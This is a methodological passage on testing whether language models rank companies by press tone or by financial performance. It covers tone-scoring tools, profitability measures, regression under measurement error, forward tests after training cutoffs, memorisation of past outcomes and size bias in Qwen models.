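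The type of account also mattered. Aravinthakshan and colleagues correlated the negativity of messages with *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's movement that the overall market doesn't explain. The correlation was −0.261 for news accounts but only −0.083 for ordinary investors, and it was not significant for bots or law firms. News accounts on X largely repeat the press, so researchers separating journalism from public discussion should count messages from these accounts as news.

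Coverage volume should be a separate measure, because companies may get more coverage when the news is bad. In *Quantitative Analysis*, each extra headline in a day was associated with a tone score about 0.004 lower. This may be because big news days tend to be bad ones. That explanation is likelier than the study's, which is that averaging pulls tone toward neutral on busy days. Averaging more headlines makes a score less noisy but doesn't lower it on average.

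A simple measure of volume is $\ln(1 + n)$, where $n$ is the number of relevant articles about the company over the whole period. The logarithm keeps a few companies with very heavy coverage from dominating, since going from 100 articles to 1,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. When many websites reprint one news agency story, the tone index should count it once. It's worth measuring volume both with and without the copies, because developers usually remove some duplicates from training data but don't say exactly which.

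### Matching the period to the model

If a model ranks companies without web search, the press coverage and company results used for comparison should both date from before its training cutoff. For GPT-4.1, a reasonable three-year period would run from July 2021 to its cutoff in June 2024. The date when results were published matters more than the period they cover. For example, a company whose financial year ends in June usually publishes its results in the following months, so its results for the year to June 2024 would be too late.

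Nobody outside the developers knows how much weight old and recent articles have in training, so it makes sense to measure tone over one, three and five years before the cutoff. It also helps to measure tone for a year after the cutoff, because those articles can't have influenced the model. If their tone predicts the ranking as well as earlier tone does, the correlation probably comes from something lasting about the companies or their reputations rather than from particular news stories.

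When a model ranks companies using web search, the period should extend to the day of the question. The researcher can also score the pages the model retrieved. If the companies operate in several countries, each country's media should have a separate index so that the researcher can compare models with different news.

### How well tone scores work

Two common ways to check a tone score are to compare it with human readers' judgments and to see whether it correlates with earnings or share prices. Two studies from 2026 show that a tool can do well on one check and poorly on the other.

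*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* first tested its twelve tools on 2,264 sentences from financial news, each with a label that all its human annotators had agreed on. Word lists matched the labels for 54% to 64% of sentences, and the Loughran–McDonald list did best. Qwen 2.5, a small general-purpose language model, reached 92.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which the study tested separately, reached 93.6%. Two specialised models scored nearly 100%, but their developers had trained them on sentences from the same collection.

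The study then scored 221 quarterly earnings announcements by 15 large US companies. Several tools gave higher scores when earnings beat analysts' forecasts, but no tool's scores were significantly related to the next day's share price. Claude's results were similar. Tone was most informative for the biggest beats and misses in an exploratory analysis that split the announcements into four groups by the size of the surprise.

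The announcements were the companies' own press releases, and all twelve tools gave them a positive average score, so these scores don't measure press tone.

Aravinthakshan and colleagues ran both checks on the same kind of text. One person labelled 400 of their messages as positive, neutral or negative, and they compared these labels with the output of five tools. Their FinBERT was trained on financial news and is not the version that Chuang and Yang tested. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

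$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. FinBERT agreed with the person 53.8% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50%, so its kappa was only 0.079.

The table compares these results with the correlations between each tool's scores and abnormal returns. More negative messages went with lower returns, so all the correlations were negative, and the table gives only their size. The graded score takes into account the strength of the sentiment, while the three-way score records only whether a message is positive, neutral or negative.

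| Tool | Accuracy | Kappa | Same-day correlation, graded score | Next-day correlation, three-way score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model | 86.0% | 0.741 | 0.082 | 0.023 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 73.3% | 0.449 | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| Loughran–McDonald word list | 55.3% | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| VADER, a word list for social media | 38.5% | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
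| FinBERT | 53.8% | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

The tools that agreed most with the human reader mostly had the strongest correlations with same-day returns. FinBERT had the strongest correlation for next-day returns and three-way scores, although it hardly agreed with the reader. Aravinthakshan and colleagues suggest that FinBERT picks up the vocabulary of bad financial news regardless of the opinion a message expresses.

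This ordering depended on which days they included. They had dropped days when a tool's score was zero, so each tool was tested on a different set of days. When they used only days that all five tools had scored, the next-day ranking by graded score was much closer to the ranking by kappa. With three-way scores, the rankings were almost unrelated. Five tools are also too few to establish a pattern, and none of these relationships remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

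When testing whether language models follow press or performance, it is better to choose the tone-measuring tool that agrees most with human readers than the one that best predicts earnings or returns. The index should capture how favourable the coverage would seem to a reader. Choosing a tool for its predictions would make the index partly a measure of performance, which the researcher wants to keep out of it.

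A tool that does well on a public benchmark may do poorly on other text. In the two studies, FinBERT matched 97.2% of labels on the financial news sentences but did little better than chance on the messages from X. A researcher should therefore also test a tool on a few hundred headlines from the study's own collection, labeled by people. At least two people should label each headline, since their level of agreement shows how well a tool could reasonably do.

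### Keeping the tested model out of the scoring

The model whose ranking is being tested should not also score the tone. A model with an unexplained bias toward one carmaker may rank it highly and also score ambiguous headlines about it as favourable, since models can score the same text differently when it names a company. The ranking and the tone index would then correlate even if the press had no influence on the model.

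A model's training data may also include what happened after a headline was published. For example, a model scoring a 2019 headline about an accounting inquiry may have been trained on reports that the company later collapsed. Aravinthakshan and colleagues tested for this by comparing lawsuits from 2002 to 2021 with ones from 2024 and 2025, which Claude Haiku was less likely to have seen in training. If training on later events were helping, Claude's advantage over the other tools should have been larger for the older cases. In the daily data, the difference in advantage was only 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.046. In a smaller comparison of whole cases, the advantage was larger for the older ones. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect.

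A word list has no learned preferences about companies, so it is a useful check even though it measures tone poorly. It pairs well with a stance model from a different developer than the model being tested, with the company's name replaced by "the company" before scoring. Models from different developers can still share preferences, because they learn from much of the same text. If switching between the two tools changes the result, the result isn't reliable enough to support a conclusion.

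### Profitability, growth and cash flow

Revenue, profit and cash flow in dollars are usually the least useful measures of a company's performance because they mostly reflect its size. A company with more shops or factories tends to have more of all three. *Return on assets* is net income divided by total assets, and the adjusted figure subtracts the median for the company's industry. The invented companies below show how much the choice of measure matters.

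| Company | Net income | Total assets | Return on assets | Industry median | Adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supermarket chain | $6 billion | $150 billion | 4% | 5% | −1 point |
| Software company | $3 billion | $30 billion | 10% | 12% | −2 points |
| Small supermarket chain | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | 8% | 5% | +3 points |

The large chain has the highest dollar profit, the software company has the highest return on assets, and the small chain ranks first after adjustment. If a model ranks the large chain highest, a researcher who used dollar profit would conclude that the model ranks companies by performance, although it may be favouring big companies.

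The industry adjustment is needed because businesses make money in different ways. Return on assets is the product of net margin and asset turnover:

$$\frac{\text{net income}}{\text{assets}} = \frac{\text{net income}}{\text{revenue}} \times \frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{assets}}$$

A supermarket might keep 2% of its revenue as profit and have annual sales of 2.5 times its assets, for a return on assets of 5%. A software company might keep 20% but have annual sales of only half its assets, for a return of 10%. Banks hold very large assets relative to their profits, so it's safest to compare them only with other banks.

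Revenue growth shows whether a company is expanding, but buying a competitor also raises it. Profit growth is harder to use because the percentage becomes extreme when the starting profit is small and meaningless when it is negative. Earnings surprises have the same problem, and ranged from −1,534% to 3,121% of the forecast across the 221 announcements in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment*. The study used rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values.

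Cash flow from operations divided by total assets is a useful check on profit. If a company writes down the value of an old factory, its net income falls but no cash leaves the business. A company can also report a profit on a sale before the customer has paid.

A simple index of fundamentals is the mean of a company's measures, each expressed in standard deviations from the industry average. If a company is 1.0 standard deviations above average on return on assets, 0.5 above on margin, 0.5 below on growth and 1.0 above on cash flow, its index is 0.5. Three-year averages reduce the effect of one unusual year. The researcher should fix the measures and weights before looking at the model's ranking, to avoid the temptation to choose ones that fit it.

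### The Piotroski score

The accounting researcher Joseph Piotroski introduced a nine-point score in 2000 to separate strong from weak companies among cheap stocks. A company gets one point for each test it passes.

| Area | Tests |
|---|---|
| Profitability | Return on assets is positive; cash flow from operations is positive; return on assets rose; cash flow exceeds net income |
| Debt and funding | Long-term debt fell relative to assets; current assets rose relative to current liabilities; the company issued no new shares |
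| Efficiency | Gross margin rose; revenue rose relative to assets |

The Piotroski score is easy to calculate from two years of accounts and doesn't depend on company size. However, five of its nine tests compare one year with the previous one, so it partly measures improvement. An excellent company with steady results might pass only the other four: positive return, positive cash flow, cash flow above income and no new shares. A company that still loses money but is recovering could fail only the positive-return test and score eight. The Piotroski score should therefore only supplement return on assets when the question is "Which company is better run?"

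### Operating measures

For some industries, public agencies publish performance figures that financial accounts don't directly show. Researchers can compare airlines on punctuality and cancelled flights, carmakers on recalls, and utilities on power cuts. These measures are close to what many people mean by a well-run company, but they only allow comparisons within one industry.

Recall figures also need adjusting for size. A carmaker with ten million cars on the road will usually recall more cars than one with half a million, so the number of recalled cars should be divided by the number sold. Each recall is also a news event, so a model that ranks a carmaker low after several recalls could be responding to either the defects or the headlines. Airline punctuality is a cleaner measure because most late flights never make the news.

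### Analysts, credit ratings and admired-company surveys

Common expert opinions of companies measure something narrower than how good a company is, and the press or past results can influence each of them.

An analyst's "buy" or "sell" is a view of the share at its current price, so even an excellent company can get a "sell". Jegadeesh, Kim, Krische and Lee reported in 2004 that analysts preferred companies with strong recent returns, fast growth and heavy trading. The 2007 draft of *More Than Words* cites studies which found that analysts are too optimistic in their earnings forecasts, and that they overreact to some information and underreact to other information. It also notes that many news stories quote analysts, so press tone and analyst ratings partly reflect the same opinions.

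A credit rating is an opinion on whether a company will repay its debts. Agencies tend to give better ratings to large companies with stable income, so the ratings partly measure size. A fast-growing, profitable company with heavy debts can have a poor rating, and a company that has never issued bonds may have none. Agencies also react to scandals and lawsuits, and a downgrade produces bad headlines.

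Surveys of admired companies come closest to measuring reputation. For *Fortune* magazine's annual list, executives, directors and analysts rate companies in their own industry on qualities such as management, products, innovation and social responsibility. They also rate explicitly financial qualities, such as soundness and value as a long-term investment.

Good results also seem to raise the scores for qualities that have little to do with finance, an effect researchers call the *financial halo*. People who know a company is profitable may assume that its products and management are good too. In 1994, Brad Brown and Susan Perry proposed a way to remove the halo. They used past financial performance to predict each company's *Fortune* rating, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. If a company's results predict a rating of 6.5 and it receives 7.2, the remaining 0.7 is the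 part of its reputation that its results don't explain.

Because of the halo, a model whose ranking correlates strongly with raw *Fortune* scores could be following either reputation or profits. A correlation with the part of the scores that remains after Brown and Perry's adjustment suggests that the model follows reputation, although executives may also know things about a company that its accounts don't show.

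### How much tone and performance overlap

Tone and fundamentals are different measures, but negative coverage can predict poor results. Tetlock and colleagues collected more than 350,000 stories about S&P 500 companies from *The Wall Street Journal* and the Dow Jones news service, covering 1980 to 2004. They counted negative words in stories published between 30 and 3 trading days before each company announced its quarterly earnings. The figures below come from the 2007 draft of their paper.

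They compared earnings $E_t$ with earnings in the same quarter a year earlier, then standardised the change using the company's previous 20 quarters:

$$UE_t = E_t - E_{t-4} \qquad\qquad SUE_t = \frac{UE_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the past changes. If a company's earnings per share rose by $0.10, and its past changes have a mean of $0.04 and a standard deviation of $0.03, its standardised surprise is 2.

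More negative words predicted lower earnings in all six versions of the test. An increase of one standard deviation in negative words went with earnings about 0.06 standard deviations lower. The analysis controlled for earlier earnings, company size, recent share returns and analysts' forecasts, so the words carried some information that these measures missed. The effect was about half that of recent share returns.

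The 0.06 figure understates the total overlap between tone and performance because the analysis had already controlled for so much. Tetlock and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that shows the overlap better. They added up earnings surprises over time for the companies with the most negative stories and for those with the least negative ones. The companies with the most negative stories were already 0.77 standard deviations behind when the stories appeared, and the gap grew to 1.76 over the next ten quarters.

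Most of the predictive power came from stories about earnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative words was associated with earnings 0.34 standard deviations lower when all the stories contained a word beginning with "earn", but only 0.02 lower when none did. Ao and colleagues found a similar difference in earnings calls. Trading on sentiment about financial results earned 6.4% a year, compared with 2.8% for sentiment about the wider economy.

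A researcher can calculate one tone index from stories that discuss earnings and another from the rest. The second index should overlap much less with fundamentals. If a model's ranking of companies closely follows the second index, their financial results are less likely to explain the ranking.

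## Separating the effect of tone from the effect of performance

A regression can estimate how much a model's score for a company changes with media tone when the company's results stay the same. But errors in measuring either tone or results can make the other look more important than it is, and the usual regression output doesn't show when this happens.

### The regression

For company $i$ in industry $k$, the regression is

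$$J_i = aT_i + bF_i + cV_i + dS_i + g_k + e_i$$

As before, $J$ is the model's score, $T$ is tone, $F$ is fundamentals and $V$ is volume. $S$ is company size, such as the logarithm of revenue. All five are measured in standard deviations, so $a$ is the *standardised coefficient* for tone, which is how many standard deviations the model's score rises when tone rises by one standard deviation and $F$, $V$ and $S$ stay the same. Software finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors, $e_i^2$.

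Tone, fundamentals and volume have to be in the same regression because otherwise the coefficient on each could include some of the effect of the others. Size needs its own term, separate from volume, because a huge wholesaler can be almost unknown to the public and a small sports car maker can be famous. The constant $g_k$ shifts the prediction for every company in an industry by the same amount, so the other coefficients depend only on comparisons within industries. Without it, a language model that rated software companies highly for any reason would seem to favor high margins, because software companies tend to have them.

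The coefficient $b$ excludes any effect that performance has through the press. If good results lead to friendly articles and the model learned from those articles, the regression attributes the effect to tone. A value of zero for $b$ would therefore show only that performance adds nothing beyond tone and the other measures, not that it is irrelevant to the ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model's scores correlate at 0.5 with tone and at 0.4 with fundamentals, and tone and fundamentals correlate at 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out volume, size and industry. The coefficients are then

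$$a = \frac{r_{JT} - r_{JF}\,r_{TF}}{1 - r_{TF}^2} = \frac{0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.40$$

$$b = \frac{r_{JF} - r_{JT}\,r_{TF}}{1 - r_{TF}^2} = \frac{0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.20$$

Even before any correction, the data don't firmly establish that tone matters more than performance, although the estimated coefficient for tone is twice as large (0.40 versus 0.20). With 150 companies, the 95% intervals would run from roughly 0.24 to 0.56 for tone and from 0.04 to 0.36 for fundamentals. The interval for the difference of 0.20 runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, which includes zero.

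Researchers often conclude that one measure matters more than another because only the first is statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated that this shortcut can give a false answer more than half the time when the two measures are equally important. Researchers should instead test the difference between the two measures' effects directly.

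Now suppose the index of fundamentals has a reliability of only 0.6, because things like one-off gains, accounting choices and unusual years cause 40% of its variance. As with an unreliable ranking, these random errors shrink the index's correlations by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.775, undoes this. The correlation between the model's score and performance rises from 0.4 to 0.516, and the one between tone and performance rises from 0.5 to 0.645. If the tone score has no errors, its correlation with the model's score stays at 0.5. The corrected coefficients are

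$$a = \frac{0.5 - 0.516 \times 0.645}{1 - 0.645^2} \approx 0.29 \qquad b = \frac{0.516 - 0.5 \times 0.645}{1 - 0.645^2} \approx 0.33$$

Performance now counts slightly more than tone, although the model and its answers are the same. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of the fundamentals index | Tone coefficient | Fundamentals coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
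| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

At a reliability of 0.4, the same three correlations would come from a model that ignores tone altogether.

### Why the noisier measure looks weaker

Random errors in the index are unrelated to the model's score, so they weaken the measured relationship between the index and the score. They also make the index a poor control for performance. Two companies with the same index value can differ in how well they really perform, and the better one probably has better press. Because the index doesn't capture this difference in performance, the regression attributes its effect on the score to tone.

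Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 summer days. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the correlation between sales and deaths was close to zero. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, they found a false relationship 92% of the time.

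Adding more companies narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't remove the bias. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* makes the wider point that saying "we controlled for" a factor doesn't show that the bias from it is gone.

The correction requires an estimate of reliability. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) describes studies that estimate it using a second measure of the same thing, with errors independent of those in the first. If two such measures of performance are equally reliable and correlate at 0.6, each has a reliability of 0.6. Accounting measures rarely have independent errors, though. Return on assets and net margin both use net income, so a one-off gain raises both, and their correlation overstates their reliability. For airlines, an operating measure such as punctuality is a better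 second measure because it doesn't come from the accounts.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a *structural equation model*, which treats performance as an unobserved quantity that several measures capture imperfectly, and estimates the measurement errors along with the coefficients. When there is only one measure, they recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities, much as in the table above.

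The range of reliabilities should cover tone as well. The correction above assumed a perfect tone score, but the tools in the previous section are far from perfect on some kinds of text. If tone has a reliability of 0.8 and fundamentals 0.6, the coefficients are 0.39 for tone and 0.24 for fundamentals, so tone again has the larger one. Errors in the model's own score matter less because they shrink both coefficients in the same proportion, which doesn't change which one is larger.

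### Dividing the explained variance

In the uncorrected example, tone and fundamentals together explain 28% of the variance in the model's score. Tone alone explains 25%, and fundamentals alone explain 16%. Adding tone to a regression that already contains fundamentals raises the explained variance by 12 percentage points, and adding fundamentals to one that already contains tone raises it by 3. Either measure alone explains the remaining 13 points, which is why the separate figures add up to more than 28%.

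One fair way to divide the shared part is to average each measure's contribution over the two orders in which the measures could enter the regression. Tone adds 25 points if it enters first and 12 if it enters second, for an average of 18.5. Fundamentals add 16 or 3, for an average of 9.5. Tone therefore gets about two thirds of the 28 points of explained variance. With the corrected correlations, tone gets 47% and fundamentals get 53%, so averaging over the orders does not correct for measurement error in the regression.

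Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces this method to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Others reinvented it from the *Shapley value*, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method needs a regression for every combination of measures, which means 32 for five measures and, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes, 1,024 for ten.

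The shares also depend on how many measures the researcher uses for each factor. If the example contained two identical copies of the fundamentals index, tone's share would fall from 18.5 points to 16.3, even though the companies had not changed. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, recommend the Owen value when measures come in groups. It first treats each group as a single measure, then divides the group's share among the measures in it. Return on assets, margin, growth and cash flow would form one group, and news tone and social media tone would form another.

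A measure can get a share of the explained variance even if its coefficient is zero. In the last row of the reliability table, tone has a coefficient of zero, but averaging over orders would still give it 31% of the explained variance because it correlates with performance. Grömping argues that whether this is reasonable depends on what causes what. If performance affected a model's ranking only by improving the press, it should get a share even though its coefficient would be zero. Tone should get no share if it merely followed performance and had no effect on the ranking. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher should report the shares as a description of the overlap, not as the effect of changing the news on the ranking.

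### Companies in the same industry

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that each company provides independent evidence, but companies in the same industry often don't. A rise in the oil price helps every oil producer's profits, a banking crisis brings every bank bad press, and a model may rate all the companies in either industry higher or lower as a group.

Suppose a study has 15 industries with ten companies each. Industry accounts for half of the variation in tone and 30% of the variation in the regression's errors, and the researcher has left out the industry constants. The variance of the tone coefficient is then larger than the ordinary formula implies, by a factor of

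$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.35$$

The 150 companies provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. Industry constants remove what companies in an industry share, but tone may also affect the model's view of banks more than its view of supermarkets.

To allow for this, the researcher can draw whole industries at random, with replacement, until there are 15 again, and rerun the regression. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the coefficients gives an interval. Standard errors *clustered* by industry make the same allowance with a formula. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, clustered by date when they studied daily share returns and by company when they studied several years of earnings calls. Resampling and clustering both tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are as few as 15 industries, so it's also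 worth leaving out each industry in turn to see whether the result depends on one of them.

### Too many correlated measures

A researcher with three tone measures, four performance measures and three time periods can run 36 regressions. Even if tone had no relationship with the ranking, about two would, on average, show a significant tone coefficient at the usual 5% level. The measures also overlap, so false findings tend to occur together. For example, a chance correlation with return on assets is likely to appear for margin and cash flow too, and can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

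Measurement error adds to the problem. If two measures are noisy versions of the same thing, each picks up some of what the other misses, so both can seem to have separate effects. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with 300 observations, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, a regression would wrongly find two separate effects more than 65% of the time. They also reanalysed data on 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires. Ordinary regressions often suggested that the extraversion scores from the two questionnaires each predicted behaviour separately, but structural equation models almost never did.

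The best protection is to choose one index for tone and one for fundamentals in advance, and report the other 35 regressions as checks. Without a main regression, the researcher can use shuffling to estimate how strong the best of the 36 results would be by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the model's scores among companies in the same industry, reruns all 36 regressions, and records the largest tone effect relative to its standard error. After a thousand shuffles, the largest effect in the real data, measured the same way, should exceed at least 95% of those maximums. Each shuffle preserves the overlap between the measures, so the test accounts for it.

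### The forward test

If the tone coefficient remains after these checks, the model could be using information in the press that the accounts don't yet show, or it could be repeating opinions that don't predict how companies will do. Results published after the training cutoff can help distinguish these explanations, because the model could not have learned those results in training.

The researcher first removes the part of tone that fundamentals and the other measures explain. In the worked example, that means subtracting half of the fundamentals score from the tone score:

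$$T_i^{*} = T_i - 0.5F_i$$

If an airline scores 1.5 on tone and 1.0 on fundamentals, its press is 1.0 better than its results would predict. With a tone coefficient of 0.40, this extra tone accounts for 0.40 of the airline's score from the model. The second step uses these amounts to predict performance after the cutoff, $Y$:

$$Y_i = \kappa F_i + \theta\,(0.40\,T_i^{*}) + \text{volume, size and industry} + u_i$$

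If $\theta$ is clearly positive, the model was using information. If it is close to zero with a narrow interval, the model was repeating opinion, at least by this measure of performance.

However, $0.40\,T^{*}$ is just the leftover tone multiplied by a constant. Any two models with positive tone coefficients and the same cutoff would get the same verdict from the same articles and accounts, even if one followed tone far more than the other. The test therefore shows whether the press contained information, not whether the model gave it the right weight. To judge the weight, the researcher can regress later performance on earlier tone and fundamentals. If the coefficients were 0.1 for tone and 0.5 for fundamentals, tone should get a fifth of the weight of fundamentals. The model in the example gives tone twice the weight of fundamentals, so its relative weight on tone is ten times too high.

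A noisy index of fundamentals can also help the leftover tone pass the test. In the example, where the index has a reliability of 0.6, the leftover tone still correlates at about 0.3 with true performance before the cutoff. Because well-run companies tend to stay well run, that correlation alone could make the leftover tone predict later results. The model would still have used information, but a better set of accounts would have contained it too.

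Profitability is a better outcome than share returns for this test. If investors already know what the articles say, the share price reflects it, so tone can predict profits without predicting returns. Over very short periods, though, tone also seems to predict returns. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) scored news from June 2024 to January 2026 and found that several models' scores predicted the next day's return, but the Loughran–McDonald word list did not do so reliably. The best model's scores explained 5.2% of the variation, which is surprisingly high for daily returns and needs replication.

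These results concern models that read a news story and judged it. No published study appears to have run the forward test on a model's ranking of companies. The test would need a long list of companies, because the effects are probably small. A study of 150 companies has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23. Detecting one of 0.06, the size of the link Tetlock and colleagues found between negative words and later earnings, would take around 2,200 companies. Older models are also easier to test, because more company results have come out since their training cutoffs. By October 2026, about two years of results were available for testing GPT-4.1, but only a few months for a model with a cutoff in early 2026.

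### When the model already knows the outcome

Decades of company results are available for testing a model's rankings on earlier dates, but the model's training text may include those results. If a researcher asks a model trained on text from 2023 to rank companies as of 2019, the ranking may reflect how they did by 2022.

Suppose this model ranks companies entirely by their 2022 profits, which it remembers, while the researcher believes it is judging them on what was known in 2019. Suppose also that good press in 2019 predicted higher profits in 2022, beyond what the 2019 accounts showed. The regression would then find a positive tone coefficient, and the leftover tone would pass the forward test. The researcher would conclude that the model had made good use of the 2019 press, although the press played no part in its ranking.

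Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) show in *The Memorization Problem* that models remember a good deal of financial history. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, for companies' month-end share prices. For dates from 2014 up to the cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. It got the direction of the monthly change right 80% of the time for the largest companies, but only 49% for the smallest. After the cutoff, it got the direction right less than 50% of the time in every size group. Memory could therefore distort a test much more for large companies than for small ones.

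Telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a system prompt that told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked it about US economic growth. It was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters. When the instruction was also added to the user's message, the model refused most questions about later quarters, but the refusals don't show that it had stopped using its memory of them. A correct answer about the past could come from skill or memory, and a model that has memorized the outcome could still give a wrong answer by imitating a less informed forecaster.

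Gao and colleagues developed a way to measure this kind of memory. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence in its recall. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. For dates in 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the combined probability stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries.

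They then had the model classify 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the model had no memory of the day, a one-step improvement in its classification, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. When it was sure it remembered the outcome, the difference was 0.30 points. Memory therefore inflated the model's apparent skill but did not account for all of it. In 2024, each step still predicted a return 0.44 points higher.

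A similar check would work for company rankings. The researcher could ask the model whether each company's return on assets rose or fell in a given year, then see whether the ranking predicts later results mainly for companies where the model gives a definite answer. If so, memory is probably responsible. If not, the model may still have memorized something that the question didn't elicit, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat the result of any such test as a lower limit on what a model has memorized.

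Another approach is to compare models with different cutoffs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over the period after GPT-3.5's cutoff, when only GPT-4o could have seen the outcomes. GPT-4o is also more capable, so a better result for it wouldn't prove memorisation. *DatedGPT* (2026) comes closer to isolating hindsight by training a series of models from scratch, each on text up to a later date. It also splits a model's signal into the part available without hindsight and the part that later training adds, and tests whether each predicts returns. For another series of models, PIT-4B, the added part strongly predicted returns. However, the rankings from these purpose-built models may differ from those of the commercial models people consult.

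Results from after the cutoff should therefore be the main test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also warn against using a small sample from after the cutoff only to confirm a large one from before it. With few later observations, a model that relies heavily on memory can look much like one with real skill.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The tone coefficient is clearly larger than the fundamentals coefficient at every plausible reliability | The ranking follows press tone more closely than performance, but only an experiment can show that the press caused it |
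| The larger coefficient changes within the plausible range of reliabilities | The data can't show which matters more |
| The fundamentals coefficient is clearly positive and the tone coefficient is close to zero | The ranking follows performance, though the model may have learned about performance from the press |
| Tone and fundamentals are both close to zero, and volume or size is clearly positive | Familiarity or size explains the ranking better than tone or performance |
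| The tone coefficient is positive, and leftover tone predicts results after the cutoff | The model was using information, but may have given it too much weight |
| The tone coefficient is positive, and leftover tone has an effect close to zero after the cutoff, with a narrow interval | The model was repeating opinion, for the outcome and period tested |
| The tone coefficient is positive, but the interval in the forward test is wide | The model could be using information or repeating opinion |
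| The ranking predicts results before the cutoff but not after it | The model probably remembered the earlier outcomes, if the later sample is large enough to show a real effect |

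## Company size and familiarity as a rival explanation

A language model may favour a company simply because it is large or has a familiar name. Large companies also tend to have good results and good press, so a preference for size can look like a response to either. The main studies of models' preferences among companies and brands measured size or popularity, but not media tone.

*Familiarity* here means how well a model recognises a company's name. It depends on what the model learned, so the number of articles about a company is only a rough guide to it.

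### Company size in the Qwen study

*Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on size. The researchers asked four Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to choose the better investment from pairs of US companies. They presented every pair in both orders, three times each, and averaged the probability that the model gave each company across all its pairings. They correlated these averages with 40 measures of the companies from 2017 to 2024, covering valuation, financial health, profitability, risk, growth, dividends and share trading.

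The table shows the five strongest correlations when the question simply asked for the better investment.

| Measure | What it is | Correlation, range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | Cash left after running costs and investment in things like buildings | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Enterprise value | Market value plus debt, minus cash | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Market value | Share price times number of shares | 0.45 to 0.50 |
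| Shares outstanding | All shares that investors own | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Floating shares | Shares available for public trading | 0.36 to 0.45 |

All five tend to be higher for larger companies. Profitability, growth and risk had weaker or less consistent correlations.

The researchers also told the models to judge by financial fundamentals. The models' preferences then correlated with free cash flow at 0.50 to 0.57, and the researchers concluded that the rankings align best with fundamentals. But free cash flow in dollars, like profit in dollars, mostly reflects a company's size, which weakens this conclusion. The researchers standardised each measure, but that only changes its units and leaves the largest companies far ahead.

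Telling the models to use fundamentals also made little difference. For the larger Qwen3 model, the correlation with free cash flow rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and for the smallest model it fell slightly. Measures that don't automatically grow with company size correlated less strongly with the models' preferences. Return on assets correlated at 0.32 and 0.34 for the two Qwen3 models, and gross margin at 0.36 and 0.39 for the two Qwen2.5 models. The models may therefore respond to profitability to some extent, but the study didn't control for size, and large companies are often more profitable.

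Earnings growth had an even weaker relationship with the models' preferences, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.10 when the question asked about growth potential. Rank correlations, which extreme values affect less, were between 0.26 and 0.29, so a few companies with extreme growth figures may have hidden a weak relationship. By contrast, market value had an ordinary correlation of 0.48 for the smaller Qwen3 model but a rank correlation of only 0.24, so a few giant companies probably account for much of the ordinary correlation.

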